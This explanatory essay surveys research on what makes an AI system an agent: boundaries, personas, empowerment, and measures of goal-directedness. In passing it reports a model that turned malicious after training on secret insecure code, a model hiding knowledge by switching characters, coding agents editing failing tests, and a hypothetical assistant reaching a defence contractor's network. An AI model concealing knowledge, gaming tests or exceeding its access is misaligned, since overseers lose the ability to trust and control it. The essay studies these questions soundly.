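Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, drew on biology to work out what makes a system an agent, and arrived at three conditions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate them as four:

- boundary: the system is an individual, separate from its surroundings
- source of action: the system itself produces what it does
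- goal: it has goals or norms, so that it can succeed or fail
- adaptive steering: it adjusts what it does in the light of those goals

Several of Barandiaran and colleagues' examples meet all but one of the conditions for agency. A kitten benefits from the warmth when its mother pulls it close, but the mother does the pulling. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors serve no goal. A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition, because it builds its own membrane, powers its own movement, and needs the food to survive.

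Defining what makes a system the source of its actions is hard. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent repeatedly change the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as a gliding bird does by moving its wings and a cliff diver does by jumping. Requiring the agent to supply the energy would exclude the bird, because the wind carries it. Measuring statistical influence doesn't work well either, because gravity dominates the descent of both the diver and someone who falls.

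### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues argue that checking each of the four conditions for agency requires first making a choice. They call these four choices a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to such a frame. A thermostat illustrates each choice.

An engineer could draw the thermostat's boundary around just the unit on the wall, which takes in a temperature and sends out a signal, or around the unit and the boiler together, which give out heat. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick counts as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Earlier work by Jiang found that some basic properties of a learning agent, including which policy is best for it, depend on where the boundary is drawn.

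Whether a thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. Under the causal definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are. Abel and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, point out that we may find an agent using one plausible set of variables and none using another.

An observer can find a goal in anything that has an output. If a thermostat breaks and always sets the room to 20 degrees, someone could say that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Someone could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Even a utility function that is always zero fits any behaviour, so the observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. One option is to accept a goal only if it helps explain what the system does.

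Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to decide which changes matter before calling a system adaptive. A working thermostat, for example, adapts its output to its input by switching the heating on when the room cools, but its rule never adapts because it always does the same thing at the same temperature. They argue that both descriptions are legitimate.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

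Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to make them. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a reference frame to later work. In physics, a formula converts a passenger's speed relative to a train into their speed relative to the track, but nobody has a formula for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another. As Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the field even lacks a standard model of an agent to start from, although it has had a standard model of an environment for decades.

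The argument also has a gap, because even if each condition requires a choice, reasonable choices may all give the same verdict about a particular system. A rock on a hillside fails under any frame someone would adopt for a practical purpose, and a bacterium probably passes under most of them. Reasonable people disagree about the thermostat because it lies between the two. Frame-dependence is therefore a serious problem for borderline cases, but it doesn't make a rock as good a candidate for agency as a bacterium.

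Observers can rank many of the frames by how well they predict behavior. If an observer draws the thermostat's boundary to include the switch but not the temperature sensor and its readings, the heating seems to come on at random. A boundary that includes the sensor is better because it makes the switching predictable. By the same test, attributing a goal to the broken thermostat predicts nothing beyond what "it always sends the same signal" already predicts.

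When frames predict equally well, the choice between them depends on what somebody wants to know. An electrician replacing the wall unit needs the narrow boundary, while a person estimating next winter's gas bill needs one that includes the boiler. Once the purpose is clear, some frames are better than others, so the choice is not arbitrary. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, though they consider it unclear which rules are defensible.

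Barandiaran and colleagues, whose conditions Abel and colleagues use, hold nearly the opposite view, that a genuine agent draws its own boundary. They argue that if an observer had to draw it, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to draw theirs, and so on. Their definition therefore requires a network of processes in which each one depends on others and helps to keep others going. A bacterium's internal chemistry produces its membrane, which in turn holds the chemistry together. A thermostat's parts do not maintain one another, so its boundary is only the one people give it. McGann's *Situated Agency* (2014) also asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or something that people ascribe to them.

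The regress is a problem only if being an agent means that somebody has drawn a boundary. A frame can be a set of criteria, which a system can meet whether or not anyone applies them. Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that modellers often have to choose what counts as a system changing the conditions of its interaction and what counts as ordinary interaction. Their account removes much of the observer's freedom, especially over the boundary, but not all of it.

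The definition from Barandiaran and colleagues would also exclude most AI systems. They say that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency, and a coding agent's work does nothing to keep the agent running. But they don't require an agent to be alive. If the dead bookseller's trading program had to pay for its own computing out of its sales, its trading would help keep it running, and it would come closer to meeting their definition.

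### Five places to draw the line

At least five things in a language-model system could be called "the agent". Suppose the shop's coding agent finished the discount repair by saving a note that the shop rounds once per basket. A month later, the developer asks for a new feature. The scaffold now uses a newer model, which reads the note before starting work.

| Where the boundary lies | What the agent remembers a month later | Its goal during the repair |
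|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nothing, because the repair did not change them | No goal about the shop, only general tendencies from training |
| One run | Nothing, because that run has ended | To fix the totals |
| The character the model presents | Whatever the text in front of the model tells it | To be a helpful assistant, in this job as in any other |
| The model with its scaffold and notes | The rounding rule, although the model is different | To fix the totals and leave a record for later jobs |
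| A team, if several agents had shared the work | Anything that a member wrote in a shared record | To complete the whole repair, though each member might know only its own part |

It can therefore be correct to say either that the agent remembers the repair or that it doesn't. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes the general point that an agent may keep its own history when its underlying model changes, and that two agents may present the same character while building up different memories. The categories can also overlap, because developers can train a model on its stored notes, which moves the information into the weights.

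Philosophers have mostly asked which of these candidates a user is talking to. David Chalmers has argued that it isn't the weights, partly because they stay the same during a conversation while what the user is talking to changes. It isn't the hardware either, because no single machine corresponds to one conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), this leads to the "virtual instance" view, in which the individual is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing happens.

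When a product switches from a standard model to a reasoning model partway through a conversation, the virtual instance view implies that the user has talked to two individuals. *Where is the Mind?* defends this view and accepts that result. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead ties the individual to the thread of memory that runs through the conversation, so the switch does not create a second one. For predicting behaviour, whether to count one individual or two depends on how similar the two models are. If the new model has different habits, the memory thread is a poor guide to what it will do next.

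The agent's boundary can also extend beyond the software. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk considers whether a person and a machine working together, or a whole group, can be an autonomous agent. She argues that definitions based on intention can't establish this, but that the approach that includes Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions can.

For lawyers, the number of agents is a practical matter. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and launches many small, cheap ones. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. According to the large models, they stayed within the user's instructions. The small ones no longer exist. The case could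 involve one AI actor, eighteen, or many more.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes that a boundary has to serve. It has to connect each action to a responsible person, and it has to sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm. For both purposes, they propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It would hold the money and computing power that the systems in charge need for their goals. Those systems would therefore share control only with others that had the same goals, and corporations that chose badly would run out of resources.

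If this worked, the unit would partly maintain its own boundary, somewhat as a bacterium does. But the argument holds only if the AI systems in charge already have fairly stable goals and can recognise the same goals in others. Otherwise, the company can still be fined, but the fine may not change what the systems do.

### An agent that lost its character

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on the model Claude Opus 4.5, told its user that it couldn't message them on Discord, a chat service, although the user was writing to it there at the time. It also referred to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the scaffold, which sent the model a description of Paul at the start of a session but left it out when the session resumed. The resumed session still included the conversation history,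 in which the model had been speaking as Paul.

This accident made it possible to change the description while keeping the weights and the history the same. The experiments used "heartbeats", automatic messages that ask an agent to check whether anything needs doing. When the scaffold left out the description after the first turn, something went wrong in 37 of 40 sessions, such as the agent treating the user's message as part of someone else's conversation. When the scaffold sent the description every turn, nothing went wrong in any of 20 sessions. Restoring a missing description brought Paul back in all 10 sessions.

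The history did have some effect. When a conversation with a person, full of details about Paul, came just before the description disappeared, the agent still spoke as Paul in all 20 sessions. When a single heartbeat replaced that conversation, the agent failed in all 10 sessions.

Some agents seemed to recover after the user contradicted them. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents "who am I talking to right now?", one answered as Paul and the rest answered as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the scorers disagreed. The original scheme gave a similar contrast, with 0 of the 18 and 15 of the 17 answering as Paul.

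The result counts against identifying the agent with its thread of memory, because the thread survived the loss of the character. It also counts against treating the character as a property of the weights alone. A user who read only the conversation would have missed the cause, because the description never appeared there. However, the experiments mainly measured how the agent spoke about itself. It might have called itself Claude and still handled the user's files in the same way. The study also tested only one model.

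Some developers keep an agent's identity outside the model. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada whose scaffold supplies a fixed statement of identity, eleven values and relevant memories at every call. Ada's design doesn't depend on any particular model. Paul's case suggests this independence is limited, because the model fell back on a character from its training when the outside description was missing.

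### A role or a stable character

Many researchers think of a language model as playing characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit the idea to several earlier writers, including janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023). A model that continues a story about two rivals for a job has to keep track of what each wants and knows, but it isn't either of them. On this view, the helpful assistant is one more character, and the context determines which character the model plays.

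Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, add an account of how one character becomes stable. A model first learns to predict text, and in doing so learns to simulate many different people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to describe the Assistant as having goals and beliefs, even if the model itself has none. The two views are therefore compatible, and differ mainly over how firmly training fixes the character.

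There is good evidence that a model can still drop or change its role:

- Without the markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a request for a poem about cats by continuing it as part of a computer file.
- While a Claude model was managing a vending machine, it promised to bring a customer's order by hand and described its outfit, a navy blazer and a red tie.
- When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it completed the sentence with making paperclips, a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. Nothing in its training is likely to have rewarded that goal.

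The evidence for a stable character comes partly from training experiments. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues attribute this to what the examples imply about the writer, since somebody who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, while somebody who writes them on request is just following instructions. A model that had only learned a coding habit should have behaved the same way in both cases.

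Researchers have also found internal states that correspond to character traits. In GPT-4o, one pattern of activity grew stronger after training of this kind, and artificially strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model misbehaved. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Other work found a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how much they behave like an assistant. This direction exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Some emotional conversations push models away from the assistant end. Changing such states changes behaviour, so they meet the causal standard for a real trait better than a description based on conversation alone.

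Some effects of training extend beyond the assistant character's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water. When continuing the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome it would prefer as an assistant, whereas the model before its later training typically gave each result a probability of about one half.

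This could mean that the model itself has preferences and the Assistant is a mask, or that the Assistant's traits have spread into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might pursue a goal by choosing which character to present.

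They illustrate that middle possibility with an invented case. A model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob's denial is true, so there is no deception if the agent is the character. But if the agent is the whole model, it reliably hides something it knows, and an investigator who examined only the characters' honesty would miss the concealment.

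The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that characters have minds. According to Keeling and Street (2026), he regards characters as projections by the user, because several models may help produce one character within a conversation. This is a reason to doubt that a single continuous mind is present, but it is a weaker objection to using the character for prediction. A company's behaviour can be predictable even though different employees answer its letters.

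A more serious weakness of the persona selection model is that it can explain away many apparent counterexamples. Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out in private that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent Assistant and failed. This may be right, but if every strange result counts as a bad performance, no result can count against the theory. They also acknowledge that researchers may find human-like traits inside models partly because such traits are easiest to recognise.

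More training through trial and error could make the theory less accurate. Programs have learned to play superhuman chess from scratch, with no human character to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require one. This kind of training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate, but that is an impression rather than a measurement.

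### Influence in both directions

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) propose a mathematical account of agency that does not address character. They suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. A system has empowerment if it can influence what it later observes, and plasticity if what it observes can influence what it does.

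The agent and its environment take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment sending back an observation. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of these exchanges. The environment is a rule of the same kind for observations.

To measure influence, the paper builds on a quantity called directed information. For two sequences of signals, X and Y, with each X coming just before the matching Y, it is:

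I(X → Y) = the sum, over every step i, of I(X₁ … Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁)

Directed information from X to Y is a sum of terms, each measuring how much the X signals so far reduce uncertainty about the current Y signal for someone who already knows the earlier Y signals. Empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, and plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions. The paper generalises the formula so that the two sets of signals can come from any two periods, such as observations from one week and actions from the next. Across a set of possible environments, the agent's plasticity is the highest value it reaches in any of them.

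Suppose a lamp is on or off at random each morning, and a mouse at a fork turns left if the lamp is on and right if it is off. Someone who sees the lamp knows which way the mouse will turn, so the mouse has one bit of plasticity per morning. This falls to about 0.53 bits if the mouse follows the lamp only nine times in ten, and to zero if it always turns left.

The main theorem is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This follows from the symmetry of the definitions, since swapping "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player's actions are the other's observations, so the degree to which Alice's play can influence Bob equals the degree to which Bob's play responds to Alice. If an environment doesn't respond to anything an agent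 does, the agent has no empowerment, however capable it is.

A second theorem sets a limit on the two quantities together, provided that both cover the same periods:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

Here m depends on the length of the periods and the number of possible actions and observations. Over ten steps with two possible actions and two possible observations, m is about ten bits. The information shared by the two sequences divides exactly into the part that flows from agent to environment and the part that flows back, so if one part reaches the limit m, the other must be zero.

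The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lamp changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn the most from the lamp but has no control over it. The lever's influence grows gradually from room to room until the rightmost, where the mouse controls the lamp completely but can learn nothing about the random process. The mouse can alternate between learning and control, because the limit applies only within the same period.

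These measures are more exact than the four conditions, and they exclude some systems. A broken thermostat that always sends the same signal has no plasticity, whatever goal somebody attributes to it. But the measures are still frame-dependent. Before calculating them, a researcher has to decide which signals count as actions and observations, which amounts to drawing the agent's boundary. The researcher must also choose the periods and the set of environments.

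The mirror theorem creates a further problem for the proposed definition of an agent. A working thermostat responds to the room's temperature and changes it, so it has both plasticity and empowerment. By the theorem, the room also has both, so under the definition it is as much an agent as the thermostat. Most people would use goals to tell the two apart, but the definition does not include them.

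The choice of environments can even change whether a coding agent counts as an agent. The paper notes that every agent has zero plasticity in a fully deterministic environment, where the agent's earlier actions fix everything it will observe. Suppose the shop's computer always gives the same response to the same sequence of commands. Relative to that computer alone, the coding agent has no plasticity and so isn't an agent, even though it reads the test results and acts on them. If the researcher includes environments in which the test results could have come out differently, it counts as an agent again. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* suggests another remedy, which is to measure how observations affect an agent's memory or internal state instead of its actions. A researcher would then have to decide whether the notes file is part of the agent.

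## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The causal test classifies a system only as an agent or not an agent. But a mouse that goes to the cheese eight times in ten still seems to be pursuing it, though less reliably than a mouse that goes there every time. Researchers have therefore tried to quantify goal-directedness. Some measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Others measure how much of its ability a system uses to pursue a goal that someone has given it. A coding agent that works steadily towards correct totals, but tests one basket when it could easily test fifty, might score high on the first measure and low on the second.

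### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy means the randomness of a policy. The score measures how much better an observer predicts the system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to the left or to the right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it approaches the cheese with probability 0.8. The calculation has four steps:

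1. The observer works out what the goal predicts. A goal alone doesn't determine how competent the mouse is, so the observer considers every level of success it could have. For each level, the observer takes the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. In these policies, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it takes the better action.
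2. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is log 2, or about 0.69. Approaching then has a weight of 2 and fleeing has a weight of ½, so the predicted probability of approaching is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8.
3. The observer rates this prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. The observer subtracts the rating of a random guess, which is log ½ = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

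In general, for a system with policy π:

MEG(π) = the maximum, over the policies π′ from step 1, of the average under π of Σ [log π′(action | observation) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

The sum runs over all the system's decisions. For the mouse, which makes only one, the scores are:

| Probability of approaching the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
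| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 0.69 |

A mouse that always flees scores as high as one that always approaches, because "it does whatever loses the cheese" predicts its behavior equally well. The paper defends this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. It also offers a version in which any system that does worse than chance gets a negative score, and the fleeing mouse gets −0.69. The sign helps distinguish systems that promote an outcome from those that work against it.

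The score doesn't depend on the units of the utility function, because β can vary. An older method fixed β at 1, so doubling all the utilities made a perfect mouse look more goal-directed, although its goal hadn't changed. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one choice between left and right to 6.9 for ten, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

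If researchers don't know what a system's goal might be, they can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. The paper also proves a result about distant goals. For example, if a system can affect next month's sales only through tomorrow's prices, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's prices, under some utility function, as towards next month's sales. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a month.

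### A gridworld with a cliff

The paper tests the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. On three moves in ten, wind blows the agent one extra square up. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10, and any other square −1.

In one experiment, researchers made the goal easier to reach by adding neighbouring squares to it. For each version, they calculated two scores for an optimal policy. The first used the game's own reward, and the second was the highest score a neural network could find by searching through possible reward functions.

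| Goal squares | Score for the game's reward | Highest score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to do well. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, although the score rises slightly at the end. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its path better than the game's own reward does. The search can miss the best reward function, which probably explains why its score was lower than the score for the game's own reward when there was only one goal square.

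The other experiment replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. As expected, both scores fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose. But when only one move in ten was random, the score for the game's reward had already fallen to 2.4, while the search still found a reward function that scored 26.1. This is probably because the model policies make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas a random move is as likely to take the agent over the cliff as anywhere else. A system that occasionally does something arbitrary and disastrous may therefore get a low score even if it pursues its goal nearly all the time.

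### What the score depends on

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers measure. Any policy that isn't random is perfectly predictable from the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the paper advises against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the outcome the system cares about. If a coding agent is trying to finish quickly and they record only whether the totals are correct, its score may be misleadingly low. The paper therefore treats a score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of evidence rather than evidence of indifference.

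The score also covers only the situations a system actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the grid. The paper suggests that calculating the score under deliberate changes to the environment, as in the causal test, might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit what the system does, but it leaves this to later work.

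The calculation can also take too much computation. It requires running many policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. CliffWorld has 40 squares, and the experiments ran on a laptop, but a coding agent can make so many different edits to a program that the same calculation may be impractical.

### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use altered versions of the mouse example. In one version there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of looking for it as any other. They conclude that the measure is too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it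 goes.

If no action changes the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so there is only one level of success to consider. The most random policy that reaches it chooses left and right with equal probability. The score is therefore log ½ − log ½ = 0, even for a mouse that always turns left. A stone in the mouse's place also scores 0, because it can do only one thing and log 1 is 0.

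Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate part of this reply. They point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviours come out as equally goal-directed. This is the right result, because no behaviour in that grid provides evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. They also say that the answer in the black hole case depends on how we formalise it. If the mouse also cares how long the trip takes, its choice may affect its utility and the score can be above 0. But that score is for a different goal. The score for the goal of ending up in the black hole is still 0, so the objection fails.

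### Finer goals and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more serious objection. They argue that it is very hard in general to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want it now or merely before another mouse gets it. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

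The measure can sometimes distinguish between similar goals if the environment varies. In an invented example, a mouse finds cheddar in half of its trials and brie in the other half. It always goes to the cheddar but moves at random when there is brie. It therefore reaches the cheese in 75% of trials, and the goal "any cheese" scores 0.13. The goal "cheddar" predicts the mouse perfectly in half of the trials and no better than chance in the rest, so it scores half of 0.69, or about 0.35. If every trial had offered cheddar, both goals would have scored 0.69.

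So the objection is as much a reason to design better experiments as a reason not to measure goal-directedness. It still has some force, because researchers can use the measure to compare only the goals they have listed, and they can always add a more specific one. Goals that predict the same behavior throughout an experiment will also get the same score, as the results on underdetermination suggest.

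Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure assumes a single agent whose utility doesn't depend on what others decide. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To do that, it needs to know the first mouse's policy, which may depend on what that mouse expects its rival to do. Game theory has methods for solving such problems, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

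However, a researcher can score one mouse without solving the whole game by recording how the other mouse behaves and treating that behaviour as part of the environment. The bluffing mouse then gets a high score if the outcome is who finally eats the cheese, though it would seem to be fleeing if the outcome were its position after one move. But the score may no longer apply once the other mouse changes its strategy, which matters for agents that work in teams and keep adjusting to one another.

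For Rajcic and Søgaard, a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* largely accepts this view by tying each score to a choice of variables. But once researchers have chosen the variables and a utility function, anyone who does the calculation should get the same score. The score is then objective relative to those choices, which may be enough for comparing two versions of the same agent.

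They propose watching agents interact in realistic simulations and looking for features of goal-directed behaviour, such as persistence. They admit that a simulation can go out of date as people find new uses for agents. This approach also doesn't entirely avoid the original problem, because someone still has to decide what the agent is persisting at.

### Effort relative to ability

MEG doesn't separate wanting something from being able to get it. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may miss the cheese often and get a low score, however much it wants it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

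goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result its abilities allow − random result)

Each result is an average over many runs. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm. The model then scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) = 0.67. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

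Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models four tasks in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. Each measurement of a block's height has a random error, typically about 10%. A model can measure a block any number of times, and averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block cuts the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
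|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Use known heights to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers too, despite random errors and irrelevant text from Wikipedia | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
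| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

To find out how well a model could do on the information-gathering task, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task, each time adding errors of the same size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the full task as it did in the test.

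Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All of the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then built its towers without doing so.

Goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers as well in the full task as in a separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the full task.

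The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of each model, at least in tasks involving blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

### Whether low effort is the right explanation

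The measure assumes that a model does its best in the separate tests, which is doubtful. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements, although its only task was to estimate the height of one block and it could take as many measurements as it liked. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this test as another indicator of goal-directedness. But if a model makes little effort in the test, the researchers will underestimate its abilities, and its goal-directedness score will be too high.

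It is also possible that the models were trying but couldn't combine their skills. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, reports that agents often fail a whole task even when they get most of the individual steps right. To guard against this explanation, Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the task. They also led the Gemini models through the separate skills one after another in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so the length of the text was not the main cause of their weaker results. Neither check shows that a model which knows the right steps can also keep track of them while doing the rest of the task.

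Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly suggests that agents often fail to discover details of their environment because developers typically optimise them to complete tasks in few steps. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Its researchers told agents to explore freely, with no task to complete, and measured what share of the things worth finding they found. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5%, but only 18.8% after further training on completing tasks. If this explanation is right, the models are pursuing the goal of finishing quickly as well as the goal in the prompt.

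Newer models have replaced all eight that Everitt and colleagues tested in the spring of 2025. They also tried some reasoning models, but left them out because these often invented the environment's replies. More recent studies suggest that too little exploration is still a problem, although they don't compare a model's results with what its separately tested skills would allow:

- *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that language models systematically explore too little when they have a fixed number of interactions. Running several attempts in parallel and summarising the work periodically both helped.
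- In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored between 61.7 and 62.7 on acquiring the evidence that their tasks called for.
- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared what reasoning models wrote about exploring with the experiments they chose. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. But a stronger stated intention to explore did not go with choosing rarer or more novel experiments, and it went only weakly with covering more of the possibilities. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, their intentions and their choices matched better.

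The last result suggests that some models explore badly because they can't tell where the useful information is. If so, part of what looks like low effort is a missing skill that Everitt and colleagues did not test separately. Their experiments are good evidence that models often do worse on a larger task than their performance on its parts would predict, but weaker evidence that the cause is a lack of motivation.

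### A key that opens nothing

When a system fails, its behaviour alone may not show whether it was pursuing something else or had misunderstood its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies both the behaviour and the internal activity of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved one square at a time through mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, using a text map that showed the walls, its position and the goal.

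The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the problem itself rather than, for example, favouring moves to the right.

In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of all the model's moves were optimal, and 75% of the non-optimal ones took it towards the key. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model's mistakes took it towards the same square when no key was there.

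Another test had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model with no preference between the routes would do so in about half. It reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress this association. The coding agent could have edited failing tests for a similar reason, if training had led it to associate passing tests with success.

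### Maps and plans inside the model

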